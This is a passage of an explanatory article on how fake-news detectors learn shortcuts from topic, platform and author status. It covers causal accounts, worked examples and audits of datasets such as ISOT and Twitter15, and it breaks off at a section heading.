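# Spurious correlations in fake-news detectors: topic, platform and author status as shortcuts, and their effects on accuracy and fairness

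## What fake-news detectors do and what a shortcut is

A fake-news detector is a program that takes in a post, a claim or a news article and labels it fake or real. Most detectors use machine learning, which means the program works out its own rule from examples that people have labelled. The usual reason for building one is scale. Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 papers on the subject in *SoK* and found that every paper on checking single claims mentioned the speed and volume of misinformation on social media. About 70% of the papers that give performance figures report accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Platforms still moderate mostly by hand, though, through user reports and human reviewers.

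One reason for the gap is that a detector can label posts correctly for the wrong reasons. It may rely on a post's topic, platform or author because these happen to correlate with being fake in the training examples.

### The task and its labels

Sattarov and Choi (2025), in *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks*, define the task as finding a function $f: T \to \{0,1\}$, where $T$ is the item to judge, 0 stands for a rumour and 1 for true information. They count any widely circulating but unverified story as a rumour, even if it later turns out to be true. Other researchers use the word only for fabrications. In practice, rumour detectors and fake-news detectors make the same two-way choice, and the names are largely interchangeable.

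To train and test a detector, researchers need a veracity label for each item, which records whether it is fake or real. Many take their labels from professional fact-checkers. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, grades statements on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire", and researchers often reduce such scales to two values. Checking items one at a time is slow, so other researchers label by outlet. They count every article from a trusted news agency as real and every article from a blacklisted site as fake, whether or not anyone has checked it. Some Chinese data sets use the rulings that moderators at Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, publish on posts that users have reported.

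The reference sites used to label misinformation do not agree closely. Xiao and Mayer cite a study of 2016 US election news by Bozarth and colleagues, in which the apparent share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40% depending on the site used.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers test a detector on labelled items held back from training and compare its answers with the labels. Suppose this test set contains 1,000 posts, 300 of them fake.

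| | Detector answers "fake" | Detector answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Label is fake | 240 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) |
| Label is real | 80 (false positives) | 620 (true negatives) |

A false positive is a real item that the detector classifies as fake, and a false negative is a fake item that it classifies as real. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label, here 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. Precision is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, here 240 out of 320, or 75%. Recall is the share of fake items that the detector classifies as fake, here 240 out of 300, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, here 0.77, and is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of real items that the detector classifies as fake, here 80 out of 700, or 11%.

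Accuracy overstates a detector's performance when most items have the same label. *Equal Truth* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Chinese collection in which 17,895 of 23,969 items are fake. A program that labelled every item fake would have an accuracy of 75% on this collection and an F1 of 0.85 for the fake class. For this reason, many papers compute F1 separately for fake and real items and report the average, called macro-F1. The always-fake program would have an F1 of zero for the real class, so its macro-F1 would be only 0.43.

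All these figures measure agreement with the label, and labels can mislead. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had two experts read 100 answers in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, disagreed with the labels of one PolitiFact-based data set. The experts agreed that the model's reasoning was valid in 55 of them. In one case, PolitiFact had marked a statement false because it came with a doctored video, but the data set contained only the statement, which would be true on its own.

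### How detectors reach an answer

The simplest detectors in current use count words. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, describes a typical one. The program turns each article into a long list of numbers, one for each of up to 50,000 words and two-word phrases. A word that occurs $tf$ times in the article, and turns up in $df$ of the $N$ training articles, gets the value

$$(1+\ln tf)\times\left(\ln\frac{1+N}{1+df}+1\right).$$

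The second factor is larger for words that appear in fewer articles. With 30,000 training articles, a word that occurs three times in an article and appears in 300 articles gets a score of about 11.8, while a word that also occurs three times but appears in half of all articles gets about 3.6. The program then rescales the list of scores so that long articles do not count for more than short ones.

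Training assigns each word a weight. In logistic regression, one of the four methods Verma uses, the program multiplies each word's value by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1 that the article is fake. It adjusts the weights to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels, with a penalty on very large weights. A word gets a high weight if it appears more often in fake articles than in real ones, whatever the reason.

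BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is first trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of text by adjusting its internal weights. Researchers then fine-tune it by attaching a small classifier, feeding in labelled posts, and adjusting the weights again to reduce errors. BERT represents each word based on the words around it, so it can use phrasing and tone that word counts don't capture. But fine-tuning still trains it only to match the labels.

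Model size alone does not change accuracy much. On Chen and colleagues' English data, a fine-tuned BERT was right 77.1% of the time, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model, was right 77.7% of the time.

Many detectors also use information beyond the text. Some compare a post with its comments, for instance to see whether the readers' emotions match those of the post. Others track how reposts spread through the network or look at the author's profile, such as the account's age and biography. But comments and reposts build up only once an item has begun to spread. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes attempts to make up for the missing early data by generating plausible spread patterns artificially.

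A prompted large language model needs no labelled examples of the task. The user gives it the article and asks for a verdict. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four commercial models to judge articles real or fake, score their credibility and give a one-sentence reason, from the article alone. Such a model cannot learn the quirks of a particular data set from its labels, unless that data set was part of its general training. But according to *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), slightly rewording the prompt can swing accuracy on the same claims, and models often invent plausible justifications. Even the same prompt can give different answers. Lai reran 249 real articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had wrongly called fake, using the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the model called 94 of them real.

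Fine-tuning can be combined with written reasoning. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 316,000 labelled claims from public sources, had three large models write step-by-step checks of the claims, and trained a small model on the most useful checks. It reached 87% accuracy on a test set drawn from PolitiFact. Trained on the labels alone, the same small model reached 40%, below the 67% it would have scored by always answering "real". Wang and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reliably work out from labels alone what connects a claim to its verdict. The label-trained model may also have scored poorly because it learned peculiarities of its training sources, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

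More reasoning is not always better, though. Wang and colleagues found that models built for long reasoning ran more checks per claim and tended to answer "fake" if any check failed. This raised recall on fakes but also made the models reject true claims too readily.

A retrieval system searches the web or a database for evidence, then asks a language model to judge the item against it. This comes closest to what a human fact-checker does, but it depends on the quality of the evidence. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) points out that reliable evidence is hard to find for breaking news. When Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 a search tool, its F1 rose on 14 of 24 data sets and fell on the other ten. Given what they found about the labels, some of those falls may not reflect real mistakes.

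### Why the text is often not enough

Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant. They had eight human experts and one AI system sort samples from 29 collections of short claims by whether the text was enough for a verdict, a web search would be needed, or even a search would not help. All nine annotators classed at least half of the claims as impossible to assess validly without a search. Longer articles could more often be assessed without one because they supply more context.

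A detector that reads only the text must still label claims that the text alone can't verify. It can beat chance on these claims, but only by using cues that correlate with the label for some other reason. Such a cue is called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the item is true, and it stops working when circumstances change. For example, if all the real articles in the training data come from one news agency, the agency's name is a shortcut.

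Many shortcuts rely on a group attribute, which is any property that sorts items into groups. The three that matter most here are topic, platform and author status. Some papers call these "sensitive attributes", a term borrowed from research on discrimination by race or sex. A group's fake rate is the share of its items labelled fake. In the English collection of Chen and colleagues, the fake rate is 56% overall and 76% for posts from Reddit.

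The following hypothetical posts, all assumed to be true, show how shortcuts can mislead a detector. The first shows the effect of topic: "Hospital trial finds daily walks lower blood pressure in people over 70." If four in five health posts in the training data are fake, words like "hospital" and "blood pressure" push the score towards fake, although they have no bearing on whether the trial took place.

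Platform can also be a shortcut. A Reddit user might write, "council just voted 7 to 2 to shut the Elm Street bridge til spring lol", while CNN would report the same vote in different words. The casual spelling indicates the kind of site the post came from, and a detector trained on data where such sites have a high fake rate will rate the post as more likely to be fake because of that spelling.

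Author status means whether the platform or data set records the author as verified, certified or known. If an account with no verification badge posts "Power is out across the harbour district, crews on site", the detector may receive the missing badge as an input, or infer it from the writing style, and lean towards labelling the post fake. Author status is less clearly a shortcut than topic or platform, because an author's track record can be real evidence about what the author posts next.

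Chen and colleagues give a real example of this problem, a true item about an early twentieth-century nun who invented a device that let blind and sighted people communicate. In its topic group, 63% of items were fake, as were 76% of items on Reddit, where it was posted, and 63% of items by unverified authors. Four of the five existing detectors they tested on it classified it as fake. They chose the item as a hard case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

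### Two kinds of harm

Suppose a detector calls every Reddit post fake. If 76% of Reddit posts are fake, its accuracy on them is 76%. If the fake rate then falls to 30%, so does its accuracy. The first harm is that the detector makes more errors when conditions change, and a test on data with the old fake rate would not reveal this. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which detectors that use text and detectors that use spread patterns both get worse when topics or patterns of spread shift.

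The second harm occurs even at the old fake rate. The rule flags all 24 of the true posts in every 100, so all of its false positives affect people who post accurate information on Reddit. A detector can have high overall accuracy even when its errors fall mostly on one group.

The second harm can also arise without training on a skewed data set. In Lai's test, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 17.5% of real entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of real hard news from the same collection. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 20.9% and 12.1%. Neither model had been fine-tuned on that collection, so the proportions of fake stories in it are an unlikely cause of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had low false positive rates on both kinds of story, with no clear difference between the two kinds, so the higher error rate on entertainment is not inevitable.

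## Why a detector learns the group instead of the truth

When most posts from one platform are fake, a detector can easily match most of their labels by recognising the platform, and ordinary training does not penalise this shortcut.

### The causal diagram

Chen and colleagues draw the problem as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The variables are an item's content, $x$, its veracity label, $y$, and a group attribute, $s$, such as its topic or platform. Ideally, the content alone would determine the label, so the only arrow would be $x \to y$. In real data sets, the group attribute influences both the content and the label, which gives $x \leftarrow s \to y$.

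The arrow from $s$ to $x$ represents differences in wording between topics and between platforms. The arrow from $s$ to $y$ represents data collection, since researchers gathered mostly fake items from some groups and mostly real items from others. Wording therefore correlates with the label for a reason unrelated to truth, and a detector can infer the group from the wording and predict that group's usual label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states more generally that a spurious correlation in text requires a factor that is informative, in the training data, about both the features and the label.

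Posting a sentence on Reddit does not make it false, so the arrow from $s$ to $y$ need not mean that $s$ causes $y$. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two other ways such a link can arise. In confounding, a hidden common cause affects both the attribute and the label, as might happen if a forum attracts people who enjoy inventing stories. In selection, an item's chance of entering the data depends on both the attribute and the label. The paper's example is a collection of films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews but most romantic comedies do, genre and rating correlate in the collection even if they don't among films in general.

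Chen and colleagues mostly describe data collection as a process of selection. A link that comes from selection can vanish in the next data set, whereas one that comes from a forum's habits may last for years. Veitch and colleagues prove that these two kinds of link can require different training constraints, which correspond to different fairness measures.

The ideal arrow, $x \to y$, is also a simplification. Thibault and colleagues found that many short claims can't be judged from their text alone, and for those claims the group may be the most informative thing a detector has.

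### The provenance signature

Verma reaches a similar account from the side of the publisher. He splits each article into veracity-bearing content, $c$, and a provenance signature, $s$, meaning the style, formatting and editorial habits of the organisation that published it. (His $s$ is roughly the trace that Chen and colleagues' $s$ leaves in the text.) His claim is that

$$I(s;y)_{\text{benchmark}} \gg I(s;y)_{\text{use}},$$

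where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the signature reduces uncertainty about the label. With two equally common labels it runs from 0 bits, when the signature is no help, to 1 bit, when it gives the label away completely. In the corpus that Verma audited, the real articles all come from the Reuters newswire and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the figure is close to 1. Out in the world, where an outlet can publish both true and false stories, it should be much lower. The benchmark score then overstates how well the detector will do in use, and neither a bigger model nor more data of the same kind corrects this.

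A detector trained on Verma's corpus learns the group instead of the truth because the corpus has no publisher with both true and false articles. If the labels are correct, a rule that answers "fake" whenever an article lacks Reuters style gives the same answer on every training article as a rule that answers "fake" whenever the article's claims are false. The training objective depends only on answers and labels, so it gives both rules the same score. Developers can add a preference for simpler rules to break the tie, but recognising a house style is much simpler than checking facts, so this would usually favour the style rule. Only articles on which the rules disagree could help, such as a false story from Reuters. Verma suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet for this purpose.

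A data set with hundreds of outlets can have the same gap if its makers label articles by outlet. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give an example from the Daily Mail, which a rating site scores low for factual reporting. In September 2018 the newspaper reported that Roy Moore, a failed US Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The story was reliable and closely resembled same-day coverage from highly rated outlets, including the BBC. It is still labelled "unreliable", because every article inherits its site's rating. An article like this could help a detector learn to distinguish the two rules if it were labelled correctly, but the inherited label reinforces the shortcut instead.

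### A worked example with two platforms

Most platform data is less extreme than this and includes at least some true posts from the worst platforms. Those posts make it possible to distinguish the two rules during training, but the detector may still rely on the shortcut.

Suppose a data set has 1,000 forum posts, 900 of them fake, and 1,000 news-site posts, 100 of them fake. A detector can recognise the platform, and it can also extract a signal from the content that is right 80% of the time for both fake and true posts on each platform. The posts then divide as follows.

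| Platform and content signal | Fake posts | True posts | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, content looks fake | 720 | 20 | Fake |
| Forum, content looks real | 180 | 80 | Fake |
| News site, content looks fake | 80 | 180 | Real |
| News site, content looks real | 20 | 720 | Real |

The best answer in each row is the more common label, and it depends only on the platform. The forum row with real-looking content shows why. Before looking at the content, the odds that a forum post is fake are 9 to 1. Real-looking content favours "true" by 4 to 1, and because the signal is equally reliable on both platforms, the odds multiply:

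$$\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{true})} = \frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{9}{4}.$$

The post is still more likely fake than true, so the best rule on these data ignores the content. That rule gets 1,800 of 2,000 posts right (90%), while a rule that used only the content would get 1,600 right (80%). In Verma's terms, the platform carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, and the content signal carries 0.28.

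The platform rule wrongly flags all 100 true posts on the forum and misses all 100 fakes on the news site. The content rule would wrongly flag 20% of true posts on each platform. Formal fairness measures build on this kind of comparison of error rates between groups.

Now suppose both platforms' fake rates become 50%. The platform rule still flags every forum post and passes every news-site post, so it is right on 500 posts from each, or 50% overall. The content rule still scores 80%. If the two platforms swapped their original fake rates, the platform rule would score 10%.

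This result holds only if the forum's fake rate is above 80%, because only then do the platform odds outweigh content odds of 4 to 1. With fake rates of 70% and 30%, the best rule would follow the content in every row. It would also do so if the content signal were right 95% of the time, because the signal's odds of 19 to 1 would exceed the forum's 9 to 1. Real content signals also vary in strength from post to post, so a real detector is more likely to lean towards a platform's usual label than to ignore the content. Real platforms can still differ widely in their fake rates. In Chen and colleagues' English collection, the rate is 76% for Reddit and 10% for CNN.

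### When a shortcut lowers accuracy without any change

A random split gives the test data the same fake rates as the training data. In the two-platform example, a researcher who used a random split would therefore prefer the platform rule, which scores 90%, to the alternative, which scores 80%. The claim that shortcuts lower accuracy applies mainly when conditions differ from those in the training data.

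Some results seem to contradict this. Chen and colleagues trained BERT with invariant learning, which seeks features that relate to the label in the same way in every group. BERT's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 81.1% in English and from 82.3% to 88.2% in Chinese. The training and test items came from the same collections. An earlier version, *Two Birds with One Stone* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explicitly used random splits and reported gains of 3.1 and 2.1 points for BERT on two English data sets.

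The two-platform example could not produce such gains because it assumes that the detector finds the best possible rule and has enough data to know the odds exactly, and real training doesn't guarantee either.

Neural networks may settle for an easy cue when a better one is available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this on artificial data with 50 features. A single cut-off on one feature separated the two labels with at most 95% accuracy, because a tenth of its values were noise. Each of the other features could separate them perfectly, but only with several cut-offs, because the labels alternated in five bands. The networks relied entirely on the easy feature and made avoidable errors on about 5% of examples. If platform is the easy feature in fake-news data and the content of the text is a harder but better one, removing platform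 could raise accuracy even on a random split. This may not happen in practice, because a text-only detector may have no near-perfect content signal to find.

Small samples cause a different problem. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Suppose the quantity to predict is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and there is also a cue $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, that gives $\hat{y} = 2z_1$. With the cue, it is cheaper to spread the weight, which gives

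$$\hat{y} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

The model uses the cue to guess $z_2$, which never varied in the training data. If $\alpha = 2$, the guess is perfect and removing the cue makes predictions worse. If $\alpha = -2$, the guess is wrong by 4 for each unit of $z_2$, while the model without the cue is wrong by only 2. Either result can occur without a change in the population, because the sample was too small. Khani and Liang prove that even a balanced data set, in which each label occurs equally often with each value of the cue, does not guarantee that removing the cue helps.

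Detectors can also overfit to rare groups. If a platform has a true fake rate of 50% but only ten posts in the training data, there is about an 11% chance that eight or more of them have the same label, giving the platform apparent odds of at least 4 to 1 by chance alone. A collection with many small platforms, or thousands of rare names and phrases, will contain many such chance patterns. A detector that learns them loses accuracy on new posts from the same platforms.

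Finally, a shortcut can lower accuracy for a minority of posts while raising the average. In the two-platform example, 200 posts (the true ones on the forum and the fake ones on the news site) go against their platform's pattern. If the detector uses the platform instead of the content, its accuracy on these posts falls from 80% to zero. Its accuracy on the other 1,800 rises from 80% to 100%, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 90%.

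Simplicity bias and small samples make gains like those of Chen and colleagues possible, but the gains alone don't show that either had an effect. Their method changes several parts of training at once, and some of these changes could help for reasons unrelated to topic or platform.

### Changes in wording and changes in fake rate

"Conditions change" can mean two different things. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For instance, forum users might start writing about a new epidemic in words that barely occur in the training data. In label shift, the proportion of fakes changes, and with it $P(y)$, but fakes and true posts each look as they did before, so $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same.

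In the two-platform example, label shift occurs within each platform. The fake rate across both platforms combined is 50% before and after, so anyone who monitored only that rate would miss the shift.

Label shift is fairly simple to correct if the detector gives sound probabilities as well as verdicts. The correction multiplies the detector's odds that a post is fake by the new odds of a fake on that platform, then divides by the old ones. On the forum, the odds of a fake have fallen from 9:1 to 1:1, so the correction divides by 9. For a forum post with real-looking content, this changes the detector's odds from 9:4 in favour of "fake" to 4:1 in favour of "true", and its accuracy returns to 80%.

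This requires knowing the new fake rate, which normally means checking a fresh sample of posts. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that a reliable content signal can sometimes replace this check. The paper calls a feature stable if its relation to the label is the same in every setting and unstable if that relation varies. Its method uses the stable feature to make provisional labels in the new setting, corrects for the errors in those labels, and relearns how to use the unstable feature. In the two-platform example, the content signal flags 74% of forum posts when 90% are fake, and 50% when 50% are fake. Someone who knows that the signal is right 80% of the time can calculate the fake rate from the flagged share. The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent once the label is known, and real wording and platform may not be.

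Rescaling a detector's odds does not correct for covariate shift. The best rule is in principle unchanged, but a trained detector only approximates that rule where it had examples, and it has learned nothing useful about words missing from its training data. A detector that relies on house style could even fail because a newspaper changed its formatting, although its reporting was as accurate as before.

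Both shifts often occur together, and a single score doesn't separate their effects. When Verma trained a detector on some topics and tested it on others, the fake rate also fell, from 46% to 12%, and F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Precision drops when fakes are rarer, because the same false positive rate applies to many more real articles for each fake one. Verma then resampled the test articles to restore the original fake rate, and F1 rose to 0.94. Most of the drop therefore came from the changed fake rate and a decision threshold that no longer suited it. The remaining loss of about five points reflects a poorer ability to tell fake from real, although the new topics also came with new sections and collection periods.

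### Whether a source's reputation is legitimate evidence

One objection to treating platform and author as shortcuts is that sensible people use them. A reader with no time to check a health claim is right to trust a public health agency over an anonymous account. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting sources, draws on decades of research into source credibility. It distinguishes presumed credibility, based on general assumptions about a source, from reputed credibility, based on third-party reports.

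Another argument for using the source is practical. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels posts by the credibility of the sites they link to. It argues that when X first recommends a post, nobody has yet ruled on its claim, so a platform that wants to act in time has to rely on the source. Even Chen and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, say they accept that such attributes are useful and object only to unfair over-reliance on them.

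*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines shortcuts as cues that correlate with the label but are not causally informative. By this definition the platform is always a shortcut, because moving a sentence from a forum to CNN does not change whether it is true. But a correlation can be reliable without being causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night is a fair guide to the tide because both depend on the phase of the moon.

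Bell and Wang also found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations applied the causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails on new data. Other reasons were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80) and that a human would not use it (53), with some papers giving several reasons. Humans do use source reputation, but it may fail on new data, be irrelevant to the task or cause harm. Some of the disagreement about source cues therefore comes from different definitions of "spurious".

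Statistics from the training data cannot determine which correlations are dangerous. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that individual features of a text correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, so someone has to use knowledge of the subject to decide. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that some suspicious features do affect the right answer. The word "not" is plausibly one of them. A detector that treats every "not" as a sign of truth has learned a bad rule, but it should still read the word in context, because deleting it from "vaccines do not cause autism" makes a true claim false.

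The truth of a claim does not depend on the platform where someone posts it, but the platform can stand in for facts that the detector cannot see, such as whether a reporter called anyone to check. A fact-checker who has already verified a claim learns nothing more about its truth from the name of the site. This suggests that source cues matter most when a detector reads only the text, and that better evidence about the claim should reduce the need for them.

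A source cue is usable evidence only if the labels came from checking the individual items. If every article inherits its outlet's rating, the outlet predicts the label perfectly by construction, and the correlation can't be used to estimate how often the outlet is wrong.

A detector can reasonably use a correlation between source and falsehood only if it comes from how the source behaves, not from how researchers chose the items. Posts gathered from a fact-checking site are mostly fake because its staff look for dubious claims to investigate. A detector that learns to distrust that site's format has learned which claims the staff choose to check. But if invented stories appear repeatedly in a representative sample of an outlet's articles, a detector can reasonably treat the outlet as evidence that an article is fake.

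Even an earned reputation goes out of date, because outlets change owners, forums change moderators, and people can move a false story to a trusted platform. Reputation remains useful evidence only where it still has the same relation to the label, or where someone keeps re-estimating that relation. A rating that the detector looks up separately is much easier to revise than a reputation encoded in a language model's weights.

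The detector also has to give the cue the right weight. Suppose it receives the forum's name and recognises forum slang, but the slang reveals nothing beyond the platform. Each cue alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that a post is fake. A detector that treats the cues as independent will multiply these odds to 81 to 1, and even strong evidence in the content may then not be enough for it to classify a true post correctly.

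A source's record is evidence of how reliable the source is, but it gives only a probability that any one post is false. It may justify sending a post to a human reviewer sooner, but it is a poor basis for telling readers that the post is false. *False memories to fake news* (2026) criticises researchers who define misinformation as any post that links to an unreliable site, partly because this definition ignores everything that is not a direct link. In the study of X, for example, matching links against lists of sites labelled only about 2.2% of the records.

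## How training data tie labels to topic, platform and author

A link between source and label can reflect the source's behaviour or the way researchers assembled the data set. Several groups have audited widely used data sets to find out which. They inspect the data rather than a finished detector. They count labels by group, look for duplicates, and train deliberately crude classifiers on information that should be insufficient to judge truth. If a crude classifier does well, it is probably using something other than truth to predict the label.

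### One newswire against a list of flagged sites

The corpus Verma audited, called ISOT, is also available on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. It contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable.

Each article has a subject field. Its value is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values, including "politics", "left-news" and "Middle-east", for fake ones. In a metadata-only test, Verma trained a logistic regression on this field alone, without the article text, and got an F1 of 1.000. The field is a poor guide to topic, since "politicsNews" and "politics" cover much the same ground, but it identifies which half of the corpus an article came from.

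Few detectors would use that field, but the text also contains clues to the label. Reuters stories usually open with a city and the agency's name, and "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also contains thousands of repeated articles, nearly all of them fake. When Verma split it at random without removing them, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) were word-for-word copies of training articles, so a detector could classify them correctly just by matching them to the training copies. The true share of copies is probably higher, because this check misses lightly rewritten ones.

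Verma then removed these giveaways and retrained the detector each time.

| What the detector could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no text | 1.000 |
| Headline and body, as they come | 0.994 |
| The same, without duplicates | 0.987 |
| The same, without the agency's name | 0.989 |
| Without duplicates or the agency's name | 0.981 |
| Also without the 100 strongest words | 0.960 |
| Also without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.926 |

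Removing both the duplicates and the agency's name lowers a detector's F1 by only 1.21 points, leaving it at 98%.

### Why deleting words does not remove the signal

For the last two rows, Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights, then deleted the top ones and every two-word phrase containing them. The deleted words included "said", "video", "featured", "getty" and the weekday names. These words reflect publishers' habits that have no bearing on whether a story is true. Reuters reporters attribute statements with "said" and name the day an event happened, while the flagged sites embed videos and credit their pictures to Getty Images.

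The score falls so slowly because many weak clues together can still identify the publisher after some are removed. Suppose two publishers differ in 100 small habits of wording, and each habit points to the right publisher 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote over all 100 is right about 98% of the time. If someone deletes 50 of them, a vote over the rest is still right about 92% of the time.

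In ISOT, many wording habits reveal the publisher, though they vary in strength and overlap. An average article contains 190 of the 50,000 words and phrases in the detector's vocabulary, so deleting the strongest cues leaves many weaker ones. Cutting the vocabulary to 5,000 entries did not reduce performance. Using headlines alone gave an F1 of 0.927, and training on only 543 articles gave 0.933. A filter strong enough to hide the publisher would have to remove most of the language, including the words that state what happened.

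A real sign of falsehood could also be spread over thousands of words, so the deletion test does not prove that the remaining signal is house style. Verma's case for house style is based on other evidence: which words are strongest, the lack of any shared publisher between the two halves of the corpus, and the detectors' near-chance ranking of claims from a different data set.

### One event, one label

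Labels can also follow a topic as narrow as a single news event. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) traces how this happened in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of posts from Twitter (now X). The datasets' creators took claims that fact-checking sites such as Snopes had already judged, searched Twitter for keywords from each claim, and kept the posts that had attracted the most attention. They then gave every post about an event that event's label: true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour or non-rumour.

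The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 of its posts are labeled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". A random split in the proportions Wu and Hooi used for their own splits would put about 54 of these posts in the training data and 18 in the test data. A detector that learned to label any post containing the name "true" would get nearly all of the 18 right. Some posts in the training and test data would even be identical. Events with more than five posts that share a label make up over 70% of both collections, so much of the data follows the same pattern.

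In PHEME, a third collection, each post has its own label, so posts about the same event can have different labels. But PHEME covers very few events. The five largest account for 96% of the 973 posts in Wu and Hooi's balanced sample. Existing detectors scored 58% to 69% on PHEME with a random split, compared with 73% to 90% on the two Twitter collections. The lower scores are consistent with the event being a weaker predictor of the label in PHEME, although the collections differ in other ways too.

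Labelling by event also produces errors. Snopes had rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014, as false because the picture was fabricated. A keyword search for "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" found a post that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph, and Twitter15 lists that post as a false rumour. The error remained even though three researchers had cross-checked the keyword matches for the original collection, as Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues (2024) note in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets*.

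Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several older collections with news from verified media accounts to get equal numbers of each label, which also ties author status to the label. In Twitter16, every post from one of these older collections has the label "true". Those posts drew comments and reposts over an average of 185 hours, compared with averages of 567 to 1,215 hours for the other three sources. A detector that uses only data on how posts spread could therefore recognise the collection a post came from.

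Wu and Hooi trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on two numbers for each post: how many comments and reposts it drew, and the length of time they covered. The classifier used no text, and none of the test events appeared in training. With four equally common labels, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The random forest was right 44% of the time on Twitter15 and 56% on Twitter16, better than any of the eight published detectors they tested the same way. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it was right 27% of the time.

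Wu and Hooi take the contrast with PHEME as a sign that the merging is the cause. This is plausible, but true and false rumours might also actually spread differently. PHEME is an imperfect comparison because its posts drew about 22 interactions each, while those in the Twitter collections drew over 400, so detectors had much less data on spread to learn from.

### Crude tests on dozens of data sets

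These audits cover four datasets, which may not be typical. Thibault and colleagues ran two quick tests on 36 datasets of short claims and, in a later version of their survey, on nine datasets of longer texts as well.

In the keyword test, a random forest predicts each item's label from only the 40 most frequent words in the data set. These words can indicate an item's topic, the event behind it or the style of its source, but not what it claims, let alone whether it is true. The test flagged six of the 36 claim sets and six of the nine sets of longer texts. The difference may come from labelling. Experts labelled most of the claim sets item by item, whereas most of the longer-text sets take their labels from the source or from crowds of volunteers and paid workers.

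The temporal test checks whether the time of posting predicts the label. Twitter numbers its posts in order, so the leading digits of a post's ID show roughly when it appeared. For other items, the test uses the date. The survey lists four claim sets and three sets of longer texts as failing, and its summary table appears to mark three more claim sets. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, time alone gave an F1 above 80%, while GPT-4, which read the posts but had no training on these collections, scored between 49% and 67%, with or without a web search. Posts about one event cluster within days, so the date can identify the event, and each event has only one label.

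A data set that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts. Many of the sets have no dates, which limits what the temporal test can find, and a shortcut can easily lie outside the 40 most frequent words. The later version of the survey comes with software for running the tests on other data. It also recommends that researchers read at least 25 items that their detector got right and 25 that it got wrong.

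The survey also reports the share of claims labelled false in each dataset, which varies widely even within a topic. FakeCovid and CoAID both contain claims about COVID-19 from the early months of the pandemic, but 94% of the claims in FakeCovid are false, compared with 6.5% in CoAID. FakeCovid draws its items from 92 fact-checking websites, while CoAID takes its true items in bulk from sources its creators considered reliable. A detector trained on FakeCovid would learn to treat mentions of the virus as a sign of falsehood, while one trained on CoAID would learn to treat them as a sign of truth.

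### How FineFake got its fake rates

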